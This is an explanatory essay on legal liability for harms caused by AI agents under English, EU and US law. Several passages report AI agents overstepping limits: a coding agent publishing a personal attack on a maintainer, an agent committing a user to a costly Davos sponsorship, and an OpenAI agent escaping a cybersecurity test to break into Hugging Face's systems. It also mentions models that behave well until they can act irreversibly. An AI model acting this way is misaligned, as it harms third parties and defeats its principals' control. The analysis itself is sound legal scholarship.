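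The final statement also discusses harms with several contributors. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that a claimant may sometimes succeed by showing that a defendant's breach materially contributed to the damage, even if the breach was neither necessary nor sufficient to cause it. That could help a victim who can prove that a developer, a deployer and a user were each careless, but not one who can prove only that the three together ran a risky system.

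Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, called the causation gap more theoretical than real and pointed to the mesothelioma cases. This seems optimistic for financial losses, since the rule from those cases may not apply to them.

### When the harmful act was the agent's own

A careless defendant can also escape liability if somebody else's act breaks the chain of causation between the carelessness and the loss. A company that makes knives is not usually liable for a stabbing, because the attacker made an independent decision. The taskforce reasons similarly about criminals who misuse AI, and thinks a developer is unlikely to be liable unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison is as strong as the taskforce suggests, since a powerful model could do far more damage than a knife if misused.

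An agent's own decision is different, because there is no criminal to sue. The taskforce compares autonomous AI to a child. If an adult carelessly lets a child do something dangerous, the child's choice does not usually excuse the adult, even if the child acted deliberately. In its draft, the taskforce considered whether a system that learns new behaviour might be more like an act of God, a natural event so extreme that it replaces the defendant's mistake as the legal cause of the harm. It concluded that courts would be slow to accept this.

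According to the final statement, it is "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI system's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* infers that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. This inference goes too far because the quoted sentence is about whether an agent's decision breaks the chain of causation, and a claimant must normally still prove that somebody was careless. A&O Shearman reports the taskforce's warning that, at higher levels of autonomy, courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable without developing the law.

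### Whether foreseeability leaves a gap

The scope of this exception depends on what counts as the same kind, which English courts have often described broadly. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy suffered severe burns when a lamp fell in and caused an explosion. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the House of Lords held the defendant liable because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable.

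On a similar approach, the developer in the visa case would only need to foresee that its model might submit real forms when the user wanted practice ones. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses an even broader version, in which developers can foresee that agents will depart from people's wishes, but not how. Yao accepts that this may establish a duty of care but objects that it does not show how to divide fault between a developer and a user. It is also too general to identify the precaution either should have taken.

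In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its work. In March the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and that overnight it had agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. In July OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Penningtons' *AI liability enters the real world* discusses the OpenAI incident alongside the taskforce's statement.

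Anyone who now runs a similar test will find it hard to argue that such an escape was unforeseeable. OpenAI also could not rely on the relative safety from liability that general-purpose developers have, because it was running the agent itself. The Davos report similarly makes it foreseeable that an agent with authority to negotiate will spend too much, and it suggests an easy precaution, requiring the user's approval above a certain sum. Published incidents therefore narrow the exception.

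However, they shrink it unevenly. A court asks what a reasonable person in the defendant's position should have known, and it cannot expect a landlord to follow AI incidents as closely as a developer does. A company that publishes an incident also creates evidence against itself for the next lawsuit, which gives it a reason to keep quiet unless the law requires disclosure. The taskforce suggests that issuing safety updates may give a developer a duty of care. A&O Shearman sees a similar risk there, but thinks the danger of being sued for not issuing updates probably outweighs it.

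The exception is probably a smaller gap than the one that remains when everybody takes reasonable care. The firm that bought the $60,000 check could foresee the remaining losses and still owed nothing. Lavy acknowledged this second gap when the statement came out. Apart from some special duties and a narrow law on defective products, English law leaves such losses with whoever suffers them.

### What Air Canada's chatbot promised

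Air Canada tried a bolder defence than unforeseeability. In 2022 its chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral, to book a full-fare ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its policy required passengers to apply before flying.

Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) recounts the airline's argument that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The airline also argued that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected both arguments. It found that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.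 The airline had to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* was an easy case for negligence. Moffatt was a customer relying on the company's own website, and the company could easily have checked the chatbot's answers against its published policy. An English court would first ask whether the chatbot was speaking for the company. According to A&O Shearman, a court is likely to find that it was if the company presents the chatbot as having its authority, but less likely if the company labels the answers as AI-generated and makes clear that nobody reviews them. A company could therefore use a disclaimer to reduce its exposure to claims from its own customers, but the disclaimer would be little use against a claim from the woman who lost her house, because she never saw the agent's messages.

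### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has since stopped anyone who built, altered or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system did the harm on its own. The rule, which AB 316 added as California Civil Code section 1714.46, took effect on 1 January 2026.

In California, the property-management firm could not defend itself by saying that its agent, not the firm, reported the wrong woman. But the law expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about foreseeability, causation and the fault of others. The firm could still argue that no reasonable company would have expected the mistake, that the bank would have refused the mortgage anyway, or that the developer was more to blame.

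The forbidden defence and the permitted ones can differ only slightly. A defendant may not argue that the agent acted on its own, but may argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had worried that the bill might keep out evidence on these points. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature (2025), senators amended it on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available. The exception in the UK statement therefore has a counterpart in California.

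Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the measure's author, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025). It may be less powerful than she suggests. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had won with the argument it forbids, and noted that victims must still prove every part of their case. The law firm Baker Botts advises companies to keep records of their testing, monitoring and human oversight, because the remaining defences will depend on them. If companies do so, the records could also help victims prove what went wrong.

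### Whether autonomy breaks negligence law

Some scholars think the law needs more than this. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, argue that an agent's independence hides the human choices behind it. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy protected material on a huge scale. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user's instruction was too general to show that the user copied anything or knew about the copying. Yao argues that if neither the developer nor the user can foresee how the harm will happen, courts end up inventing foreseeability afterwards.

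The copying example is less of a problem for negligence than for copyright. Copyright liability may require an act of copying or specific knowledge of it, but a negligence claim depends on whether the user or developer should have taken a precaution, such as limiting what the agent could download. A court can consider that even if the instruction was vague, and giving a vague instruction may itself be careless.

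Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, attributes this view to technological exceptionalism, the belief that a new technology must need new law. Herbosch thinks that current law can cope, given targeted adjustments. Older products and services caused similar problems. For example, long before AI, courts had to decide cases in which a patient died after careless treatment but might have died anyway. Herbosch does accept that complex, opaque systems cause special difficulties.

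Medical negligence law offers a solution to the 50 per cent problem. Many American states let a patient collect part of the damages when a doctor's carelessness destroyed a chance of recovery. If courts treated the unchecked agent's victims the same way, the victims would receive half of the $10 million. With a 2 per cent chance of the accident, the firm would expect to pay $100,000 a year, which equals the expected harm that the check would have prevented, so it would have good reason to spend the $60,000. However, England's highest court rejected this approach for medical negligence in 2005.

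The comparison with medicine supports Herbosch's claim that the problem is old, but it is weaker evidence that the solution will transfer. Researchers have studied large groups of patients, so doctors often know roughly how many recover with and without a treatment. There may be no comparable figures for an agent that a firm has connected to its own accounts and given an unusual task. Herbosch also limited the analysis to current and foreseeable AI systems that perform specific, targeted tasks. The agents Yao describes in 2026 take on far more varied work.

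### Judging what the agent did

Two proposals from 2026 would have courts look more closely at the agent's behaviour while keeping liability with people and companies. Yao would start with the log of the user's interaction with the agent. In the Davos case, the log should show that Heyneman asked for meetings and never approved a sponsorship. A court could then identify where the agent went beyond its instructions and ask who should have prevented it.

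Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for the developer's duty of care. Roughly, a developer would have to build an agent that checks its actions against the limits it was given, makes its uncertainty clear, confirms important steps with the user and keeps a record that investigators can use. An agent built this way might have asked the landlord to confirm the tenant's identity before contacting the credit bureau. The standard would make breach easier to prove, because a victim could point to a missing confirmation step without explaining how the model works.

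Mukherjee and Chang would examine three features of an agent as indirect evidence of human fault. They would use the goals it pursued as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for the standard of care. A court would then work out how the developer, the deployer, the user and the agent each contributed to the harm. The safety design is the most useful of these features in a negligence case, because people chose it and could have chosen differently. The agent's predictions are weaker evidence, because a model may be able to predict a harm that nobody at the company had thought of, and it would be unfair to treat the company as if it had known.

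Both proposals rely on records that the defendant usually controls, so they would need either a duty to keep those records or a rule that counts missing ones against the defendant. The proposals would make careless developers easier to identify without changing what careful ones owe. A developer could meet every part of Yao's standard and still sell an agent that occasionally reports the wrong woman, who would bear the loss herself unless another rule applied.

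## Liability without fault for defective products and dangerous activities

Strict liability refers to two different rules. Under product liability, a producer pays for harm that a defect in its product causes, however careful the producer was. Under the rule for dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, whoever carries on the activity pays for the harm, even if nothing was defective. The woman who lost her house would probably lose a product liability claim if the agent that reported her was as accurate as any developer could make it, but a rule covering all harm from such agents would compensate her.

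### What counts as a defect

American law recognises three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, such as a crack in a bottle. A design defect is present in every unit. A product may also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning. Liability for manufacturing defects is the strictest, but it rarely helps people harmed by AI, since bad behaviour usually comes from the model itself rather than a faulty copy. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, therefore treats such behaviour as closer to a design defect.

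Courts mainly use two tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk by enough to justify its cost. This comparison is nearly the same as the Hand formula and gives the same result. If the developer could build the $60,000 check into the agent, the agent is defective without it. Once the check is added, the agent passes the test and the victims bear the remaining $100,000.

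The consumer-expectation test could go further. It treats a product as defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Everyone knows that a kettle should not explode, so a person whose kettle explodes needs little other evidence. It is harder to say what people expect of an agent that is usually right. Suppose an agent that looks up debtors picks the wrong person once in 10,000 searches, and a careful clerk does so three times in 10,000. The person it wrongly picks can say that nobody expects a stranger's debt on their credit record. The developer can reply that nobody expects perfection, and that its agent is better than the clerk. Such an agent will make some mistakes even when it works as designed, so one harmful mistake doesn't prove a defect.

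The rate of mistakes is better evidence. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that every pacemaker or implanted defibrillator in a series with an abnormally high risk of failure could count as defective, without proof that a particular patient's device would have failed. Someone harmed by an AI agent could similarly argue that this version makes mistakes far more often than comparable ones. But pacemaker manufacturers knew roughly how often a normal device fails, and there may be no normal rate for an agent doing an unusual task.

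A claimant who proposes a better design also has to show that it is better overall, not only that it would have spared her, because reducing one kind of error often increases another. An agent that demanded more proof of identity would report fewer strangers but also recover less rent. Similarly, retraining a model to fix one failure may cause a different one.

*Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) is a template for state legislators that tries to make defects easier to prove. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. It would declare frontier models to be products and list factors for courts to consider, including testing before release, protection against misuse and whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time. Most of these factors concern how carefully the company behaved, so much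 of the trial would resemble a negligence trial. Victims would benefit more from the requirement that developers keep records for at least six years, because a court could count missing records against the developer.

Clear malfunctions are easier to judge. Ramakrishnan contrasts a chatbot that encourages a user to kill himself with one that offers a doctor a plausible but mistaken diagnosis. Encouraging suicide is strong evidence that something was wrong with the model or its testing. A mistaken diagnosis is weaker evidence, because even excellent diagnosticians are sometimes wrong. Ramakrishnan would let victims of clear malfunctions put their case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. Confusing two women with the same name is a borderline case, because good clerks also make that mistake.

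### The European Union's new rules

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces European product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Products already on the market by then stay under the older rules.

The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it online. It does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A company that sells an agent under its own name counts as the manufacturer, even if it bought the model from someone else. The model's developer may also be liable, as the maker of a defective component.

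A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. The directive's preamble says that a manufacturer whose design allows a product to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. This answers part of Matthias's argument about the lift that taught itself a bad rule, because the manufacturer could not escape liability by pointing out that it never wrote the rule.

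Under the 1985 rules, a producer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The new directive removes this defence where the defect comes from an update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A developer that changes its model every month therefore stays responsible for each version. But releasing a better version does not by itself make the old one defective.

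The largest changes concern proof. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and the court can protect trade secrets while doing so. The court must then presume a defect in any of three situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The harm comes from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

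If a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes causation too. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

These rules could change the result for the victims of the firm that skipped its check, who had only a 50 per cent chance of proving that the check would have saved them. If the missing check made the agent defective and they suffered the typical kind of damage, the firm would have to prove that the loss would have happened anyway, which it could hardly do with even odds.

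But they would first need to have suffered a loss that the directive covers. It compensates individuals, not companies, for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and for the loss or corruption of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial loss, invasions of privacy or discrimination. The woman who lost her mortgage would get nothing under it, nor would a user whose agent bought an unwanted Davos sponsorship, nor would Matthias's delayed executive, who lost only money. The directive is much better suited to cars, robots and chatbots that injure people than to office agents, which mostly spend money and send messages.

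Foreseeability also matters in one of the defences. A manufacturer escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. It should rarely succeed for a type of failure that other developers have already published, but it might for a new type.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people bringing fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. It could have helped victims recover financial losses where national law already covers them. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Victims seeking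 compensation for financial losses still depend on the law of the country where they sue.

### American courts and two proposals in Congress

American courts have traditionally treated software as a service, so strict product liability usually did not apply to it. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* weakened that rule. Megan Garcia sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son, who had formed a close attachment to one of its characters, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed and treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

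The ruling came before any trial, when the judge has to assume that the claimant's facts are true, and it does not bind other courts. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. Other rulings differ on whether apps and platforms are products. Ramakrishnan cites a Missouri appeal court that held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product, and a Californian court that held in 2023 that social media platforms were not. Juries can apply product liability to automated systems, as one did in *Benavides v. Tesla*, but that case concerned a car.

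Even if every court followed *Garcia*, product liability would apply only to products that a company sells or distributes. Ramakrishnan points out that this leaves out stolen models and models that a developer uses only internally. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests, so a product liability claim over the break-in would probably fail.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, which would classify AI systems as products throughout the United States. Lanphear, a product liability lawyer at Reed Smith, identifies four grounds for liability in the bill: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and a "defective condition" that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. The last is the main route to liability without fault, but Lanphear notes that the bill does not say what counts as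 a defect in software. A court could infer a defect if the harm is of a kind that "ordinarily" results from one. Lanphear doubts that anyone can say what ordinarily happens with a large model, since its output depends on its training, its safeguards and the user's instructions.

The bill is harsher on companies that break safety rules than the European directive is, because it would treat their products as defective without letting them argue otherwise. It also covers more kinds of loss, including financial and reputational injury, so the woman who lost her house could sue. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the property-management firm would normally drop out of her lawsuit if the developer was available to answer it, unless the firm had substantially modified the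 agent or deliberately misused it. If the developer was bankrupt or out of reach, the firm would take its place and could then try to recover the money.

Lanphear thought the bill unlikely to pass as written, and Congress has not passed it. Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act is at an earlier stage. Her news release of 7 October 2026, carried by Targeted News Service, called it a discussion draft, which a legislator circulates for comment before introducing a bill. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over what their agents do. The woman in the example is such a third party, because she never used the agent. For now, she would have to rely on existing law.

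### How much of an activity is worth its risks

A liability rule can affect how much people do something as well as how carefully they do it. The Harvard economist Steven Shavell has argued since 1980 that a negligence rule addresses only care. Under that rule, careful drivers pay nothing for the accidents they still cause, so they have no reason to drive less.

The firm with the $10 million risk is in the same position. Suppose its agent earns $120,000 a year before the cost of the check and any damages. The firm buys the check, which leaves $100,000 of expected harm.

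| Each year | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Income from the agent | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Cost of the check | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Damages the firm expects to pay | $0 | $100,000 |
| Firm's expected result | $60,000 profit | $40,000 loss |
| Expected loss left with victims | $100,000 | $0 |

Running the agent costs $160,000 in total: $60,000 for the check and $100,000 in remaining harm. Under negligence the firm pays only for the check, so it keeps the agent running even though the agent costs society more than it earns. Under strict liability the firm pays the full cost, so it switches the agent off. Skipping the check would not help, because expected damages would rise to $200,000. If the agent earned $180,000, the firm would run it under either rule, and strict liability would change only who bears the harm.

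The argument assumes that victims can trace their losses to the agent and that the firm has the money to pay them. It also assumes that a court in a negligence case would never ask whether the firm should have used the agent at all. Gabriel Weil, the leading advocate of strict liability for AI, considers this a real limit of negligence law. If current science offers no way to prevent a particular failure, a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken.

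Ramakrishnan disagrees, because courts can find that it was careless to do something at all. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a case about a cricket ball that hit a woman outside the ground, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground if playing there creates a substantial risk. In 2014 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to use. If a developer releases a model knowing that it might do something terrible, a jury is unlikely to excuse the developer just because nobody knew how to prevent the harm.

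This answer works well for dramatic cases but less well for routine use. As Ramakrishnan accepts, few judges would let a jury decide whether a driver had a good enough reason to take the scenic route. They would probably be just as reluctant to examine whether a property-management firm needed its agent to chase every small debt. Shavell's argument therefore matters most for agents that do large volumes of ordinary work and regularly cause losses.

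### Treating AI development like blasting

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing frontier AI to blasting and keeping a pet tiger. People are legally liable for harm from such activities even if they took reasonable precautions, because the activities are uncommon and remain very risky even with those precautions.

The requirement that an activity be uncommon is a problem for this comparison. Under the most recent American restatement of tort law, an influential summary that courts often follow, a common activity cannot count as abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan expects models with dangerous abilities to become common as more companies learn to build them. Courts have also generally imposed strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities on people who use dangerous things, not on those who sell them. Shavell thinks it is a mistake to restrict strict liability to uncommon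 activities. His reasoning about routine losses applies to driving, which is common and kills many people, so there is much to gain from making drivers consider how much they drive.

A legislature can ignore these limits. Tsalidis (2026) drafted a second template, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, for the Future of Life Institute, which published it in July 2026. The model bill would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. It would apply only to developers that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training and had a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm. Those developers would have to pay for any such harm, without proof of carelessness or a defect, and could not argue that the model had acted autonomously. Like the AI LEAD Act, the bill has no force until a legislature adopts it.

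Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, substantial injury to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths and injuries can be totaled over twelve months across all of a developer's models. If separate conversations with its chatbots caused 100 suicides in a year, the developer would be strictly liable for them, but if they caused 99, the families would have to rely on other law. A family that sued early in the year might not know whether strict liability would apply.

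The $10 million loss and the lost house are far below these thresholds, so the bill does not cover the routine harms for which the activity-level argument is most persuasive. It also exempts deployers, who would remain liable only under other laws. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) defends the exemption on the ground that deployers can do little to test or repair a model, and that developers use contracts to shift liability onto them. The bill would void such contracts. The exemption makes sense if the danger lies in the model, but a deployer that connects the model to a power grid has made its own risky decision, which the developer may not know about.

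Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, would be strictly liable only for reasonably foreseeable harm within five years of release. Ramakrishnan argues that victims may also be unable to prove which model an attacker used if it was downloaded, because the developer has no record like the logs a company may have when it runs a model on its own servers. Under strict liability, this gives developers a selfish reason to choose the riskier form of release. The same reason exists under negligence, but choosing the riskier form without a good justification could count as carelessness.

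### Using small accidents to charge for large risks

Nobody could pay damages large enough to cover the worst harms that a frontier model might do. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes that courts charge for part of that risk earlier, when a related but smaller accident happens. Courts would do this by awarding punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation, even without the malicious or reckless conduct that they normally require.

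In simplified form, the idea behind the formula is

D = e × U ÷ p

where D is the punitive award, U is the expected yearly harm from the catastrophic risk, and p is the yearly chance of the smaller accident. The last term, e, is an elasticity: the percentage by which the catastrophic risk falls when the developer reduces the smaller risk by 1 per cent.

Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a $10 million accident, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The expected yearly harm from the catastrophe is $100 million. If the two risks rise and fall in proportion, e is 1, and the punitive award after a small accident is $100 million divided by 0.02, or $5 billion. A developer that reduced the chance of the small accident by a tenth would save $10 million a year in expected punitive damages, which equals the reduction in expected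 harm from the catastrophe.

Without the elasticity, e, the award could encourage a developer to spend its money on preventing the small accidents that lead to lawsuits while leaving the catastrophic risk unchanged. Weil acknowledges this danger and wants the formula to give heavy weight to how closely the two risks are connected. If preventing the small accident reduces the large risk only half as much, e is 0.5 and the award falls to $2.5 billion. If it doesn't reduce the large risk at all, there is no award.

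A court would have trouble estimating these numbers. Experts disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe by much more than a factor of ten, and a chance of 1 in 10,000 would raise the $5 billion award to $50 billion. The award would also have to satisfy the US Constitution. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and this one is 500 times. Weil would also send part of the money to a fund for AI safety, which makes sense because the victim of the small accident has not suffered the catastrophe.

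A deeper limit, which Weil concedes, is that liability can deter large disasters only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones. In some of the scenarios that worry safety researchers most, a court would have no smaller accidents to punish, because the model would behave well until it was able to do something irreversible.

### Useful systems and benefits to other people

Strict liability may also stop activities that are worth having. Suppose the firm's $120,000 agent also gives other people $70,000 a year in benefits that the firm cannot charge for. Its total value is $190,000 and its full cost is $160,000, so society gains $30,000 a year from it. The firm still expects to lose $40,000 under strict liability, so it switches the agent off, whereas under negligence it keeps the agent running. Ramakrishnan considers this a powerful objection for general-purpose models, which are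 especially likely to benefit people who never pay for them. He suggests vaccines as a precedent, since liability has probably driven some useful ones off the market.

In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), a case about a traction engine, an English judge gave the traditional reply that a machine should not run if it does not earn enough to pay for the damage it does. That is convincing only if the machine's earnings reflect all the good it does. Shavell and Weil's better reply is to keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits. Weil (2024) argued in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that grants, tax credits or prizes could go to AI development that helps other people. With a $70,000 subsidy, the firm in the example would keep its agent.

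Ramakrishnan answers that a subsidy would have to be very precise. For example, answering questions about safe doses of a medicine might earn a developer $5,000 a year, prevent $30,000 of harm to patients and lead to $10,000 of injuries through misuse. Under strict liability, the developer would lose a net $5,000 by answering, so it would train the model to refuse. A general subsidy would not change this, because the developer would receive it whether or not the model answers. Only a payment tied to those answers would help, and no government could run such a scheme for everything a general-purpose model does.

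The strength of this objection varies with the system. A debt-recovery agent mostly benefits the landlords who pay for it, so strict liability for its mistakes would deprive others of little. A negligence rule keeps useful agents running partly by leaving losses with people like the woman who lost her house, who may receive none of the benefits. Public compensation could pay her without forcing the agent off the market, but it would give the firm no added reason to limit the agent's use.

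Misuse strengthens the case against a general rule of strict liability. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner uses the lessons to empty someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Few people would hold the developer liable simply because its model taught well. Limiting strict liability to exceptionally dangerous abilities avoids this result, but someone must then decide which abilities qualify. The ability to attack a power grid autonomously probably does. The ability to find flaws in complicated software is harder to classify, because defenders need it to repair those flaws. Ramakrishnan thinks courts would have to weigh risks against benefits to draw the line, much as they already do in negligence cases.

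Both rules can also discourage companies from looking for dangers. Test results may help victims prove that a model caused their harm, and evidence that a company knew of a risk can expose it to punitive damages. Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove carelessness. Causation may be all they have to prove, which makes evidence of it more damaging to the company. Ramakrishnan, who prefers negligence to strict liability, concludes that neither is enough by itself, and that government bodies or independent experts should have the power to check that developers investigate these risks.

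## Treating the AI system like an employee

When a van driver carelessly hits a cyclist during a delivery, the driver's employer owes the cyclist damages, even if it took every reasonable precaution in choosing and training the driver. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, meaning one person's liability for a wrong that another person committed. The rule is difficult to extend to AI agents because only a person can commit the wrong that the employer pays for. Extending it still seems natural, since AI agents now do work that employees used to do.

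### How an employer becomes liable

A victim who sues an employer must prove an employment relationship or something very like it, a wrong, and a link between the wrong and the job. To establish the relationship, American courts look for a right to control the "manner and means" of the work. Cheng-chi Chang (2026) stresses in *Algorithm as Agent* that the right is enough even if the employer rarely uses it.

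The employee must also have committed a wrong, usually negligence, which the court judges as if the victim had sued the employee personally. If the van driver did nothing careless, the employer owes nothing under this rule.

Finally, the wrong must be closely connected with the employee's job. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus, although his employer had told its drivers not to. The company had to pay because he was doing his job, though he did it badly. In 2020, by contrast, the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable when an auditor with a grudge put the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online.

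The agent that bought a sponsorship when its user wanted meetings at Davos resembles the bus driver because it exceeded its instructions while pursuing its user's goal. A court would find it harder to classify an agent that pursued a goal nobody had set.

### Why employers pay

The oldest justification for making employers pay for their staff's mistakes is control. An employer can tell its staff how to work and dismiss those who are careless, and liability gives it a reason to do so. Courts no longer require detailed control. For example, a hospital is liable for a surgeon's negligence even though no manager could tell the surgeon how to operate. By that looser standard, a firm controls its AI agent quite well, although usually only the developer can retrain the model.

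Employers can also spread losses. A serious injury can ruin a cyclist financially, whereas a delivery company can insure against it and charge its customers slightly more. This is true whether a human or a machine made the mistake, but AI may make the insurance harder to price. Clerks at a thousand companies mostly make mistakes independently, whereas a bad update to a model that all those companies use could cause the same mistake at every one of them on the same day.

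Fairness is the justification that carries over best. A business that profits from an activity should bear the losses typical of it. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v United States* (1968), a Coast Guard sailor came back drunk from shore leave and damaged a dry dock by opening its valves. Judge Henry Friendly doubted that making the government pay would prevent such accidents, but he held it liable because sailors who return drunk are a normal hazard of keeping a ship in dock. Confusing two people with the same name is just as typical of automated debt recovery. This argument doesn't require the agent to be a person. It is also the main one for enterprise liability, which makes a business bear such losses whoever was at fault.

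### A mistake without a wrongdoer

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does. Mandagere explains that this is because the system is not a person in law. An employer can still be liable for an employee who uses an AI system carelessly. American law has the same difficulty, because the 2006 restatement of agency law describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Some scholars would solve this by giving AI systems their own legal duties, but no such duties exist yet.

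Suppose a lift maintenance company employs clerks to read fault reports and decide which need an engineer the same day. A clerk in a hurry reads a report that a lift's doors have struck someone and marks it as routine. The next morning, the doors break a visitor's wrist. A reasonable clerk would have marked the report as urgent, so the company owes the visitor £40,000, even though it trained the clerk well and checked a sample of the work every week.

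Now suppose the company has given the job to an AI agent. The company compared several systems, tested the best one on thousands of old reports and found that it missed fewer urgent ones than the clerks did. A supervisor checks a sample every week. The agent marks the same report as routine, and the doors break the same visitor's wrist. The company, the supervisor and the developer all took reasonable care. The agent cannot have been negligent, so the visitor may get nothing.

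Other defendants are unlikely to be liable. The building's owner can rely on *Haseldine v Daw* (1941), in which an English court held that an owner who had hired competent lift engineers had taken reasonable care. Strict product liability probably doesn't help either. Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers tangible goods and is unlikely to cover pure software.

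The difference also affects the company's choice between clerks and software. Suppose the clerks would carelessly miss five urgent reports a year, the agent would miss two, and each missed report would lead to a £40,000 injury. A reasonable clerk would have caught all of them.

| Each year | Clerks | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent reports missed | 5 | 2 |
| Harm to visitors | £200,000 | £80,000 |
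| Company pays under present law | £200,000 | £0 |
| Company pays if the agent counts as an employee | £200,000 | £80,000 |

The company should switch, because three fewer people will get hurt. But under present law it saves £200,000 by switching, which is more than the improvement in safety justifies. It would save the same amount with an agent that missed five reports, provided that choosing that agent was reasonable. If AI agents counted as employees, the company would still save £120,000 by switching to the safer agent, but it would save nothing by switching to one that was no better than the clerks.

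The visitor would have had a claim before the company automated the job, and he lost it through a decision he had no part in. This is one reply to the objection that people have always borne the loss when a well-maintained machine fails.

### Duties that a business cannot hand over

The taskforce's final statement, unlike its draft, discusses one way around the problem. Some duties are non-delegable, which means that whoever owes them stays liable after giving the work to somebody else. Examples include an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to its patients. If an NHS trust buys a diagnostic tool and a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot defend itself by blaming the developer, because, as Mandagere explains, diagnosis is an integral part of the care the trust has undertaken to provide.

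If the AI system is treated like an employee, patients don't have to find a careless doctor. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) advises clinicians to record the prompt they gave a tool and why they agreed with its output. This is sensible for clinicians, but a patient's claim against the trust need not depend on whether they did it.

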